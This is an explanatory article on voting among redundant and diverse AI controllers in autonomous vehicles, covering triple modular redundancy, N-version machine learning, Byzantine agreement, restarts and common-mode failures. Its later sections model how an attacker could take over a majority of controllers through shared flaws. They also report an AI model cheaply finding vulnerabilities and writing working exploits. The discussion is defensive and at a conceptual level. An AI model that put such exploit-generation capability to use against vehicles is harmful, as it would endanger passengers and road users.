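# Voting among diverse AI controllers in autonomous vehicles, and how common-mode failures defeat it

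## What does it mean for AI controllers to vote on a car's actions?

An autonomous vehicle is driven by a controller, an AI system that turns sensor data into proposed driving actions, such as steering or braking. Some designs put several controllers in one vehicle, on separate computers, and add a voter, which compares their proposals and passes one on to the brakes, steering and motor. The voter follows a fixed rule, such as a k-out-of-n vote, which accepts a proposal when at least k of the n controllers support it. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the car will still do what two controllers agree on if the third breaks down, makes a mistake or is hacked.

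Engineers developed this kind of voting in the 1950s and 1960s for computers whose parts kept burning out, and it works very well for that purpose. AI controllers also fail for other reasons, some of which can affect every controller in the car at once.

### What a controller does, and why it cannot just stop

Engineers usually divide driving into four steps. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the things around the car, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a parked van in front of her. Prediction estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds; the cyclist will probably swing out to get round the van. Planning picks a path and a speed that leave her room. Control turns the path into a steering angle, a brake pressure and a motor torque. The sequence repeats many times a second. Some newer controllers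 use a single neural network to go from camera image to path, with no clear boundary between perception and planning, but they do the same job. An early error can affect every later step, so if perception misses the cyclist, planning may work correctly and still choose a path that hits her.

When a desktop computer crashes, it usually does no harm beyond stopping. Flight computers were once similar. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978), which presents an experimental aircraft computer of the 1970s called SIFT, describes the computers on the jets of the time as "not critical", because the crew could take over a failed computer's function or do without it. A car with nobody at the wheel has no human to take over. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), the American robotaxi company Waymo gives this as the reason for the redundancy in its onboard computers.

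A car that cannot finish its trip must keep driving well enough to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving, though a proposed amendment to the UN's draft rules on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses "mitigated risk condition". *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) points out that the SAE definition has no criteria for which stop is acceptable in which situation. This matters because a stopped car can be a hazard. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, froze at the same time. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Nobody was hurt, but Caixin Global (2026) described minor collisions and passengers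 climbing out amid traffic.

Some part of the car must keep working after the main controller fails. The simplest arrangement is a fallback, a separate and usually simpler controller that takes over. Waymo (2016) described one in its early cars, a secondary computer whose only task was to monitor the main computer and, if it went offline, to pull over or stop, preferably not in the middle of an intersection. This kind of fallback suits obvious failures, since even a very simple monitor can detect that a computer has stopped responding. It is harder to detect a controller that keeps issuing wrong commands on time and in the correct format. Comparing it with other controllers is one of the few ways to catch this failure while the car is moving.

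### Three copies and a voter

Comparing two controllers can reveal a fault but can't settle what the car should do. If one proposes to brake and the other to carry on, something has gone wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show where. Sailors had a rule for ships' clocks that they should take one or three to sea, but never two. With three controllers, the car can outvote the one that disagrees with the other two and keep operating without a pause.

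The theory goes back to John von Neumann, who lectured at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) argued that error is as much a part of a machine's workings as its logical design is, and that a designer has to plan for it. One of his building blocks was the "majority organ", a component whose output follows the majority of its inputs. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed what has since become the standard form, triple modular redundancy, in which three identical modules do the same work and a voting circuit outputs the majority result. A module can be anything from a single adder to a complete computer. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO had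 already used the scheme in the 1950s, the computer that guided the Saturn rockets used it in the 1960s, and NASA engineers came to describe it as a popular choice for spacecraft.

The case for it rests on a short calculation. Suppose that each of three controllers fails on a given occasion with probability p, and that their errors are independent, which means that one controller's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority fails if exactly two controllers fail or if all three do. Any particular pair fails while the third controller works with probability p²(1 − p), and three controllers make three pairs. All three fail with probability p³. The total is

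3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, this comes to about 0.000003. If each controller fails once in a thousand occasions, a majority of the three fails about once in 330,000.

The improvement shrinks quickly as the controllers get worse. At p = 0.1 the majority fails with probability 0.028, which is less than four times better than one controller alone. At p = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and above that the majority is more likely to be wrong than any one controller. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy is a "lever" for a system that is already reliable and of little use to one that is not. Voting also helps less as time passes. In their model parts fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, so by the end of one mean time to failure a single computer has about a 37 per cent chance of still working, while three whole computers and a voter have about 31 per cent.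 They proposed voting more often, inside the computer. If designers divide the computer into 60 modules, triplicate each and vote after every one, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

That figure assumes perfect voting circuits, but voters can fail like any other component. Lyons and Vanderkulk needed 67 modules instead of 60 when the voting circuitry worked 99.9 per cent of the time. They found that beyond roughly a thousand modules, adding more voters reduced reliability overall. They also triplicated the voting circuits so that the computer could keep working if one failed.

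Driving does not fit this model neatly, because each output in the 1962 analysis is a single binary digit. With three modules there is therefore always a majority, and two modules that are both wrong must agree with each other. In a car, one failed controller may propose swerving left, another an emergency stop, and the working controller something else. No two proposals then match, and the result is a stalemate, a vote in which no proposal gets the support the rule requires. For driving, then, 3p² − 2p³ is the probability that the working controllers lose their majority, and the probability that the car carries out a wrong action may be lower. Two working controllers can also disagree, one proposing to overtake a cyclist and the other to wait behind her, so a stalemate can occur even when nothing has failed.

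The larger difficulty is that multiplying p by p is valid only if the failures are independent, which Lyons and Vanderkulk listed among their assumptions. The voter does not make the failures independent, so some other part of the design must.

### From identical copies to different ones

Parts that wear out fail roughly independently of one another. Software doesn't wear out; its failures come from bugs, which every copy of a program shares. Given the same input, three copies of a faulty program will normally produce the same wrong answer, so the vote for that answer will be unanimous.

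Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a way round this in 1977, called N-version programming. One group writes a specification of what the program must do. Two or more teams then each write a version from that specification without talking to each other, using different algorithms and programming languages. When the versions run, another program collects their results at agreed points and decides among them, in the simplest case by taking the most common answer. Deliberate differences between components, meant to make them fail on different occasions, are called diversity. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate programming efforts would make identical faults much rarer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the stronger claim that the versions fail independently in 1986, and rejected it. Engineers have nonetheless used the method in railway switching and in the flight controls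 of airliners.

Researchers have since applied N-version programming to machine learning, where the versions are trained models. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the standard example for image classification, in which three models classify the same picture and the majority decides. The models may differ in their architecture or training, or they may receive pictures from different cameras. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use both kinds of variation, with several cameras on one simulated car. They also note that a model's predictions depend heavily on the algorithm and the quality of the training data, which changes the problem Chen and Avizienis studied. Their teams shared a written specification that someone could read and check. Nobody can write a complete specification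 of what a pedestrian looks like, so the training examples take its place. Two models trained on the same examples therefore share, in effect, the same specification and its gaps.

Nagao and Machida illustrate the limits of voting with two detectors that look at the same picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A rule that accepts anything at least one detector reports gets the person and the bicycle right, but would also accept every false alarm. A rule that requires unanimity gets only the person, and no rule can recover the dog. From this they derive bounds that hold for any way of combining the outputs. The system is right in at most the share of cases where at least one version is right, and in at least the share where all of them are. The choice of voting rule matters only between those two limits. To raise the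 upper limit, a designer needs a version that is right where the others are wrong.

### What makes controllers fail

Voting works best against random hardware faults. A cracked solder joint, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, affects one computer without affecting the one beside it, so identical copies of a controller are enough. Protection improves if each controller has its own channel, meaning its own sensors, computer and power supply, because otherwise one blown fuse can disable all three controllers. Even then, faults are largely but not fully independent, because heat and vibration reach every computer in the car.

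Design and training errors are in the software from the day it ships, and they appear whenever the car meets a situation that triggers them. A controller that has never had an overturned lorry in its training data may fail at every overturned lorry. For these errors, p in the calculation measures how often such situations occur on the road, and identical controllers will fail in them together. Voting protects against these errors only through diversity, and only to the extent that the controllers fail in different situations.

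It is doubtful whether p means anything in a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the conditions. A failure rate of one in a thousand offers little protection if someone can look for the thousandth case and stage it. Voting can still help, because an attacker who compromises one controller, gaining control of its output, has gained only one vote. In computer security, this aim is called intrusion tolerance. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) defines a system as intrusion-tolerant if it provides correct service while intrusions occur. The common way to build such a system is to replicate the service over several computers. But if those computers run the same software, a flaw that lets the attacker into one may well let him into the rest.

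In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several controllers fail at once. Suppose three companies, working separately, each supply a controller for the same car, and all three controllers rely on a single front camera. A passing lorry throws mud over the part of the lens where a pedestrian would appear. All three controllers report a clear road and propose to keep going, so the voter approves the proposal unanimously. It receives the same proposals as it would on an empty road. Even rare shared causes can make the vote fail much more often than it would if the controllers failed independently. If each controller fails once in a thousand occasions, and one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that affects all three, shared causes alone defeat the vote with probability 0.00001. That is more than three times the total failure probability calculated by assuming independence.

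## How is a voting driving system built?

In a voting car, the path from the sensors to the brakes splits among several controllers and joins again at the voter. Most of the engineering goes into the split and the join. The controllers have to work on the same scene, finish at about the same time and produce outputs that a simple component can compare. Three prototypes from 2023 to 2025 do this, but each uses voting for only one part of the driving software, such as lane detection, rather than having complete controllers vote on what the car should do.

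### From sensor frame to brake command

Each cycle has to begin by giving every controller inputs from the same moment, because otherwise their proposals can differ even when nothing has failed. Suppose three controllers are driving a car towards a parked van at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second. If one of them uses a camera frame a tenth of a second newer than the others' frame, it places the van 1.4 metres closer and may propose harder braking. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) suggest preventing this with lock-step operation. Every AI module processes frame t, waits until the group has settled on an output, and then moves on to frame t + 1, so the group can run only as fast as its slowest module.

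*On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows most clearly how much waiting this involves. Stoffel ran a lane-detection program on two control units (onboard computers), each with its own voter. The design started from the fact that chips fast enough for neural networks do not reach the highest safety level of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard lets a designer reach that level by combining two independent, lower-rated components.

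The lane detector took about 90 milliseconds per image. The two copies received their images at nearly the same time, but their computers' operating systems interrupted them at different moments, so one copy usually finished first and its voter had to wait for the other. On a test bench, voting added an average of 4 milliseconds on one channel and 6 on the other. Stoffel then put the system into a heavy truck with a separate camera for each copy. The timers that released the images were slightly out of step, and the averages rose to 8 and 14 milliseconds. Voting took only about 2 milliseconds with a program that just calculated digits of pi, so most of the extra delay with the lane detector was waiting time.

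Next, Stoffel's voters compare outputs by exchanging hashes, which are short fingerprints of each output. The comparison is quick, and it catches even very small errors because outputs that differ by a single bit almost certainly have different hashes. It works only if healthy copies produce exactly the same bits, which in practice means running the same program. The two applications, which Stoffel describes as independent, are instances of the same software. The comparison can therefore expose a hardware fault in one computer, but not a flaw in the lane detector that both copies share.

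Diverse controllers almost never produce identical outputs, so their voter needs a tolerance that sets how close two outputs must be to count as the same. The more the controllers differ, the looser the tolerance has to be, and the more easily a wrong output can count as agreeing with the others.

The voter also needs a deadline, because a controller that has crashed will never send a proposal. If enough proposals match in time, the voter sends one of them to the brakes, steering and motor. By then, the next frame is ready to process. Designers must decide separately what the car should do when too few proposals match.

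### Where to put the vote

Designers can apply the vote to the objects that perception reports, the trajectories that planning produces, or the commands sent to the actuators (the brakes, steering and motor). A vote can correct errors only in earlier steps that run in more than one copy, so everything else is still a single point of failure.

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, tested voting on detected objects. They gave a car in the CARLA driving simulator up to three versions of the object detector YOLOv5 (small, medium and large), which all received the same camera images. To imitate memory faults and attacks, the researchers overwrote weights in some of the networks with random values, which could make a damaged detector fill the image with false boxes. With three versions running, the voter accepted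 an object if two of them gave it the same label and drew nearly the same box around it. If they could not agree, the voter reported nothing and the car kept its current speed and acceleration. The car drove a short single-lane route behind another vehicle ten times for each combination of detectors.

| Detectors in the car | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision |
|---|---|---|
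| One healthy | 0 of 10 | none |
| One damaged | 9 of 10 | 89 to 119 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 6 or 7 of 10 | 64 to 66 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 of 10 | none |
| One healthy, two damaged | 5 or 7 of 10 | 272 to 335 |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 | 187 |

*Where a row gives two values or a range, Wen and colleagues tried more than one combination of detector sizes.*

Two healthy detectors outvoted a damaged one every time. One healthy detector beside two damaged ones still prevented some collisions and delayed the rest, probably because random damage causes different errors in each network, so the two damaged ones seldom report the same false object. The two-detector system crashed less often than a damaged detector on its own, but its crashes happened sooner, because when its detectors disagreed, the car received no report of the vehicle ahead and kept driving.

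These results provide little evidence about errors that the detectors share, because the three versions are different sizes of one design and the researchers created faults by randomly damaging one network at a time.

Wen and colleagues also set a strict test for "nearly the same box". They required an intersection over union above 0.8, meaning that the area the two boxes share must be more than 80 per cent of the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size fail this test if one is shifted sideways by a ninth of its width, which is two pixels for a distant pedestrian 18 pixels wide. A voter could therefore discard a real pedestrian whom two detectors had both found. After the vote, a single planner decides how the car moves, so voting on objects gives no protection against a planner that steers into a correctly detected obstacle.

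At the other end of the software, *Toward resilient autonomous driving* (Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp, 2023) applied voting to actuator commands. It used Apollo, the open-source driving software that Baidu maintains and uses in its robotaxis. Three identical copies of Apollo's Control module, which carries out the last of the four driving steps, sent commands to a voter, which compared those with timestamps in the same 5-millisecond window. If two copies agreed, the voter passed the command on; if not, it skipped that window. One of the three copies put out random noise across the whole range of possible commands.

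The simulated car drove for two minutes through ten busy intersections and kept a stable path. The voter skipped fewer than one vote in 2,000, and its output differed from a healthy copy's by less than 0.1 per cent. Voting added 2 milliseconds of delay, and each extra copy needed 70 megabytes of memory. These results are good evidence that such a vote is fast enough for driving and uses little enough memory. They are weaker evidence about faults, because random noise almost never matches another copy's output and is about the easiest fault to outvote. A copy that steered slightly but steadily to the left would have been a harder test. All three copies also ran on one desktop computer, so the experiment could not show what separate hardware would add.

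The three copies took their trajectory from a single Planning module. If that module had planned a path through a pedestrian, all three would have followed it and agreed with one another. For voting to cover the whole chain, the car would need three complete controllers, each with its own perception and planning.

The vote on trajectories lies between these two and would catch errors in perception, prediction and planning together. Lucchetti and colleagues consider it computationally feasible, because Apollo's planner needs little memory and no graphics processor, but they left it for future work. Comparing the trajectories is probably the harder part. Overtaking a cyclist and waiting behind her can both be safe, but the average of the two plans might hit her, so the voter has to pick one complete plan. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a small set of actions, such as "brake",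 "continue" and "swerve left", which are easy to count. But after a vote for "swerve left", the car still needs an exact path from one of the controllers that voted for it, and one of those controllers may be faulty. The path itself would therefore need a second check.

### How many controllers are needed

The number of controllers needed depends mainly on whether the designers can trust the voter. Suppose that the voter never fails, that up to f controllers may be faulty, and that all healthy controllers propose the same thing. The faulty controllers can then produce at most f matching votes, so if the voter requires f + 1, at least one must come from a healthy controller. The system needs f + 1 healthy controllers to reach that threshold without any faulty ones, which makes 2f + 1 controllers in all. Masking one fault takes three controllers, and masking two takes five.

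Lucchetti and colleagues relied on this rule and argued that the voter could be trusted because it has under 100 lines of code. They noted that the operating system underneath remained a single point of failure. Other designs avoid the three-way vote. *Computer-aided design of fault-tolerant hardware architectures for autonomous driving systems* describes a car with two control units, each of which computes everything twice and compares the results. If a unit's two results differ, it switches off and the other unit drives. This design needs four processors to survive one fault, but no component has to work out which of several disagreeing units is right.

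A system without a single trusted voter needs more controllers. A car might have one voter at the brakes and another at the steering, so that the failure of one doesn't disable both. If one healthy controller votes to overtake a cyclist and another votes to wait, a faulty third controller can send "overtake" to the steering voter and "wait" to the brake voter. Each voter then receives a two-to-one majority, and the car pulls out and brakes beside the cyclist. The third controller has a Byzantine fault, which means it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers.

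Components can guard against a member that sends conflicting messages by relaying what they receive to one another, but three components are too few to handle even one fault. Suppose A sends B the message "brake", and C reports to B that A's message was "carry on". B can't tell whether A sent two different messages or C misreported the one it received. Adding a fourth component, D, solves the problem. If C is faulty, B has A's own message and D's accurate report against C's false one. If A is faulty, B, C and D all relay its messages accurately, so they end up with the same three messages and can apply the same rule to them. Robert Shostak, Marshall Pease and Leslie Lamport worked out the general result around 1980, in connection with the experimental aircraft computer SIFT. Agreement despite f Byzantine faults takes 3f + 1 participants, so four for one fault and seven for two.

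This holds for unsigned messages. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge and arrives within a known time, C can't misreport what A sent, and three participants can agree even if one is faulty. Even with signatures, a majority of the controllers must be healthy for a vote to identify which ones computed the right answer.

The best-known protocol for reaching such agreement is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. It needs 3f + 1 participants even though they authenticate their messages, because it is designed to stay consistent however late a message arrives. deVadoss and Artzt adapt it to AI modules. With four controllers, one of them acts as leader, and a decision goes through three rounds:

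1. In the pre-prepare round, the leader sends its proposal, say "brake", to the other three.
2. In the prepare round, every controller tells the others which proposal it received. If the leader sent different proposals to different controllers, this is where it comes out. A controller goes on only when three of the four, counting itself, have the same proposal.
3. In the commit round, every controller that has got this far tells the others so. When three have done so, the decision is final. Without this round a controller would know that enough of the others had seen the proposal, but could not be sure that the decision would survive a change of leader.

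The brakes can act as soon as two controllers deliver the same decision, since at most one of the two is faulty.

The group needs agreement from only three of the four controllers because one may be silent. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is healthy. A healthy controller doesn't commit to two different proposals, so the car can't end up with two final decisions. deVadoss and Artzt give an example with five modules, one of them possibly faulty, in which the car acts once "3 (or 4)" have signed off. With five modules, PBFT's guarantee requires four, because two groups of three may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one.

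In the version that deVadoss and Artzt describe, the three rounds take 27 messages among four controllers and 90 among seven. This need not be slow inside a car. Castro and Liskov's system added less than a millisecond to each request, and a data bus on the Boeing 777 uses special hardware to reach Byzantine agreement in about a microsecond. Agreement takes longer when the leader fails, because the others have to wait for a deadline, choose a new leader and start again. A car has to allow time for that delay in every cycle.

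The extra controllers use far more computing resources than the messages do. Lucchetti and colleagues measured the resources each part of Apollo used on a test drive. Perception and prediction together took almost 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. Four copies would need about 40, but the high-end graphics card in their test computer has 24. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues name this kind of overhead as one reason duplication and design diversity are hard to use in autonomous vehicles.

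deVadoss and Artzt's paper, from April 2025, is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its architecture has 3f + 1 isolated modules, preferably from different vendors and with different designs, hardware and training data. They may influence one another only through the vote, and a supervisor restarts any module that keeps losing. In the paper's driving example, five modules look at an object on the road. Four take it for a plastic bag and one takes it for a person, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt offer this as a case of the majority correcting an error, which it is if the object is a bag.

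The example also points to a difficulty with using PBFT for driving. Castro and Liskov built it to make copies of a program carry out the same requests in the same order, so that identical copies reach identical results. Diverse controllers can propose different manoeuvres even when they are all healthy. They need a rule for accepting a manoeuvre they would not have chosen themselves, and PBFT does not provide one. It also guarantees only that the healthy controllers settle on the same proposal, not that the proposal is right.

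### Restarting a controller that loses votes

A three-controller system that has lost one controller can't outvote a second faulty one, so the usual solution is to restart the outvoted controller. If that controller needs data from earlier frames, for example to track a cyclist who has passed behind a van, it must get that data from the others before voting again.

In Stoffel's design, two computers run the lane detector, and a third has it loaded but paused. If the two hashes differ, the third computer processes the same image, and its hash shows which of the two was wrong. A voter shuts down the faulty copy and the third computer replaces it. The faulty copy then restarts and later returns to its original role. Because one spare computer can stand by for many programs, Stoffel estimates that driving software that fills ten computers would need 21 under this scheme, compared with 30 under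 ordinary triple redundancy.

In tests on the bench and in the truck, Stoffel deliberately falsified one hash, and the system found the faulty copy, replaced it and processed all 1,000 images. The switch took up to 3.2 seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h covers 71 metres. Stoffel puts a human driver's reaction time at about 1.7 seconds. On the bench, waking the paused program took about 1.2 seconds, and processing its first image, for which it had to allocate memory, took another 0.8. The proposed remedy is to have a simpler safety chip follow the last good trajectory during the switch. Stoffel ran each test only once and used a single truck, and the scheme does not yet work for programs that depend on earlier frames.

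Apollo's perception module is too large to run in three copies, so Lucchetti and colleagues ran one copy and tried restarting it. Loading its neural networks took 3.7 seconds. To cover that time, they stored the latest predictions of where each nearby object would be over the next 8 seconds and fed these to the rest of the software. In light traffic, the car kept driving normally. When they triggered the restart one second before a busy intersection, the system rated its stored predictions as too unreliable and stopped the car until perception came back. They describe this as a demonstration and did not evaluate it thoroughly.

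Restarting a controller clears corrupted memory and may remove an intruder, but it does not help when the controller is outvoted because of its training, since the same network reloads with the same weights. The controller that is often outvoted may also be the one that detects what the others miss, and a supervisor that keeps removing it takes away the diversity the design was meant to provide.

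Some designs also restart copies that seem healthy, on a schedule, in case an attacker has secretly taken one over. According to Lucchetti and colleagues, this works only if a full round of restarts takes less time than an attacker needs to take over more copies than the vote can tolerate. If the car restarts its n copies k at a time, and each restart takes a time T, a full round takes ⌈n/k⌉ × T. Three copies restarted one at a time, at 3.7 seconds each, take 11.1 seconds. Only two copies are running at any moment during that round, and two can't outvote a fault, so the car needs a fourth copy to stay protected throughout. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023) used a numerical model to calculate that regular restarts could improve the reliability of a multi-version perception system by more than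 13 per cent, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions about how often faults and attacks occur.

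## How much harder does voting make it to take over a car?

The prototypes so far had to cope with random noise, overwritten weights and a falsified hash. An attacker can pick a fault that the voter is likely to accept, and can cause several faults at once. In *Facing the Safety-Security Gap in RTES*, Völp, Kozhaya and Esteves-Verissimo argue that safety analyses of real-time systems overlook this because they dismiss combinations of faults that would almost never occur by chance. An attacker who already controls part of the system may easily produce such a combination.

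Voting forces an attacker to break into more than one controller. The extra work depends mostly on how much the controllers have in common, and an attacker who can bypass the vote avoids that work.

### Planning for a break-in

*Intrusion Resilience Systems for Modern Vehicles* (Shoker, Rahli and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a mainstream car has more than 100 million lines of software, spread over sometimes a hundred or more small computers. Attackers can get in through mobile networks, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and USB ports. Some security products monitor the car's internal network for intruders, but those that look for traces of known attacks miss new ones, and those that look for unusual behaviour need a definition of normal behaviour, which is hard to write. Even after a correct alarm, these products can do little more than drop messages or cut a computer off from the network.

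Intrusion tolerance means designing a system to keep working even when some intrusions succeed. Verissimo, Correia and colleagues argue that this is necessary because complex systems will always have vulnerabilities. *Intrusion-Tolerant Autonomous Driving* (Völp and Verissimo, 2018) applies the idea to cars. In its design, healthy components outvote compromised ones while they are in the majority, and the car keeps precomputed fail-safe actions ready to stay safe under attack. The system also runs at the majority's pace, so the car can meet its deadlines as long as most components are fast enough, often enough.

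Shoker and colleagues worked out a more concrete design, in which several computers each run a version of the same program, and the program may change its state only when enough of them agree. With four computers, three must agree, as in PBFT. Nobody has to recognise the attack or know which computer it hit. The researchers timed two agreement protocols over a simulated car network. On the slowest network, one took 8 to 12 milliseconds per decision. The other, which uses trusted hardware to stop a computer from sending conflicting votes, took 4 to 6 milliseconds.

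Those delays are short compared with the 90 milliseconds that Stoffel's lane detector needed for each image. But every copy ran on one desktop machine and nobody attacked the system, so the test supports the claim that the design is fast but didn't examine its security. The programs Shoker and colleagues have in mind, such as those that control door locks or check software updates, also give identical results from identical inputs, unlike diverse driving controllers.

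### Two flaws or one

Suppose an attacker with a certain budget has a probability of 0.1 of taking over any given controller within a year. If the three break-ins are independent, the formula for a two-out-of-three vote gives a probability of 0.028 that the attacker takes over a majority.

Now add a shared flaw, perhaps in a library that all three controllers use, which the attacker finds with probability 0.05 and which opens all three. The attacker wins outright with probability 0.05, and in the remaining 95 per cent of cases still has the old chance of 0.028:

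0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077.

| Chance of breaking into each controller separately | Chance of finding a shared flaw | Attacker controls a car with one controller | Attacker controls a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

*The car with one controller is assumed to contain the same shared flaw.*

Voting cuts the risk by almost three quarters without the shared flaw, but by a little under half with it. If the maker then makes each controller ten times harder to break into separately, the risk to the three-controller car falls only from 0.077 to about 0.05 (last row), because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. The figures are invented, and 0.028 is probably too low even for controllers with nothing in common, since an attacker skilled enough to break into one is more likely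 than average to break into a second.

The same reasoning applies to the attacker's costs. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of breaking into the three controllers, from least to most expensive. The attacker needs only two controllers for a majority, which costs c₁ + c₂, so spending more to secure the strongest controller doesn't raise the total. If a shared flaw costs S to find and use, the attacker pays whichever is less, S or c₁ + c₂. In the extreme case, the three controllers are identical, so one exploit (a working method of using a flaw) opens all of them, and S is the cost of a single break-in.

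Using diverse controllers increases an attacker's work only linearly. With 2f + 1 different controllers, the attacker needs f + 1 separate exploits, so adding two controllers requires only one more exploit. By contrast, each extra character in a password multiplies the work of guessing it. In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014) object to relying on diversity alone because a patient attacker can keep up with linear growth. Cars of the same model also share their software, so an attacker may be able to use the same exploits on a whole fleet.

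The attacker needs both exploits to work at the same time, and the maker may find and fix the first flaw while the attacker is still looking for the second. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) counts this delay as a separate benefit of diversity.

### How many flaws do different systems share?

Garcia and colleagues also tried to measure how often one flaw exposes several systems to attack. They selected 2,270 flaws in 11 server operating systems, recorded between 1994 and 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each flaw affects. They counted how many flaws each pair of systems shared, then repeated the count for a machine with no extra applications that an attacker could reach only over a network. The second count is closer to the case of a controller in a car.

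| Pair of operating systems | All shared flaws | Shared flaws on the stripped-down machine |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 2 | 0 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 1 | 1 |

Systems with a common ancestor share much of their code and therefore many flaws. Unrelated systems share few flaws, and on the stripped-down machine roughly a third of the 55 pairs shared none. Only seven flaws affected four or more systems, and one of those affected six. That flaw, like several of the others, was in the code that handles internet connections, and it let an attacker make a machine unavailable but not take it over. Three of the seven gave an attacker full control.

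The researchers then tested whether past records help in choosing a good combination. Using one of their methods and data up to 2009, they picked NetBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows Server 2003 for a group of four stripped-down machines. No two of these systems had a recorded flaw in common in 2010 or 2011. Combining different releases of related systems can also help, although older releases may not run on current hardware. Of 136 pairings of Debian and Red Hat releases, about 85 per cent had no recorded flaw in common.

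This is encouraging evidence for diversity, but it concerns servers from at least fifteen years ago, and the database contains only reported flaws. However, counting every shared flaw as a shared break-in is pessimistic, since each system may need its own exploit. Garcia and colleagues also cite a less favourable count, in which 21 per cent of 2,356 published vulnerabilities affected more than one vendor. That count included applications, which a car's controllers may share even when their operating systems differ.

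Shoker and colleagues think carmakers are well placed to buy diverse implementations, because many suppliers build to common standards. In their example, four computers each run a different vendor's implementation of AUTOSAR, a standard architecture for car software. They expect the implementations to fail separately but did not count the flaws the implementations share. An error in the standard itself could appear in all four.

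### What AI does to the price

The need for a second exploit protects the car only if that exploit is expensive, and in 2026 AI tools have been lowering the cost. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its own AI model. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

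The most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD allowed a crash but not a takeover. On FreeBSD, it produced an exploit that gave a remote attacker complete control. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked the new model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

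These results affect both parts of the cost argument. If each exploit used to cost $500,000 and now costs $50,000, a second, different controller still doubles the attacker's cost, but it adds only $50,000 instead of $500,000. It also adds less delay, because an attacker can search for both flaws at once. Repairs have fallen behind. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a scheme to give defenders early use of the model, reports serious flaws in every major operating system. In a May update, Anthropic counted more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws found with about 50 partners, and named verification, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck. A carmaker can no longer count on patching the first flaw before the attacker finds the second.

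*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, disputes that this model is better than others at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail to explain why so few of the flaws have been patched. If other models are just as good, attackers have more tools to choose from, which does not improve the outlook for cars.

Nobody in these tests tried to break into two different driving controllers, so we can only guess what that attack would cost. The attacker would also need a way to reach each controller, and much car software is closed, though Carlini and colleagues say the model can work on closed software too. Defenders can run the same searches. A carmaker could try every flaw it finds in one controller on the others before the car goes on sale, which would be a direct way to reduce S. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to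 benefit more in the long run but warn of a difficult period before then.

### Restarting faster than the attacker

If the car restarts every controller from a clean copy each night, each break-in ends that night, so the attacker has to compromise two controllers on the same day. With the earlier probability of 0.1 a year, the chance that a given controller is compromised on a given day is about 0.0003. The chance that two are compromised on the same day at some point in the year is about 0.00009, compared with 0.028 without restarts.

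That calculation assumes that break-ins happen at unrelated times, but a sensible attacker would coordinate them. Someone who has prepared two exploits can use both within a minute of each other. A restart removes the intruder but not the flaws, so the same exploits will work again the next day.

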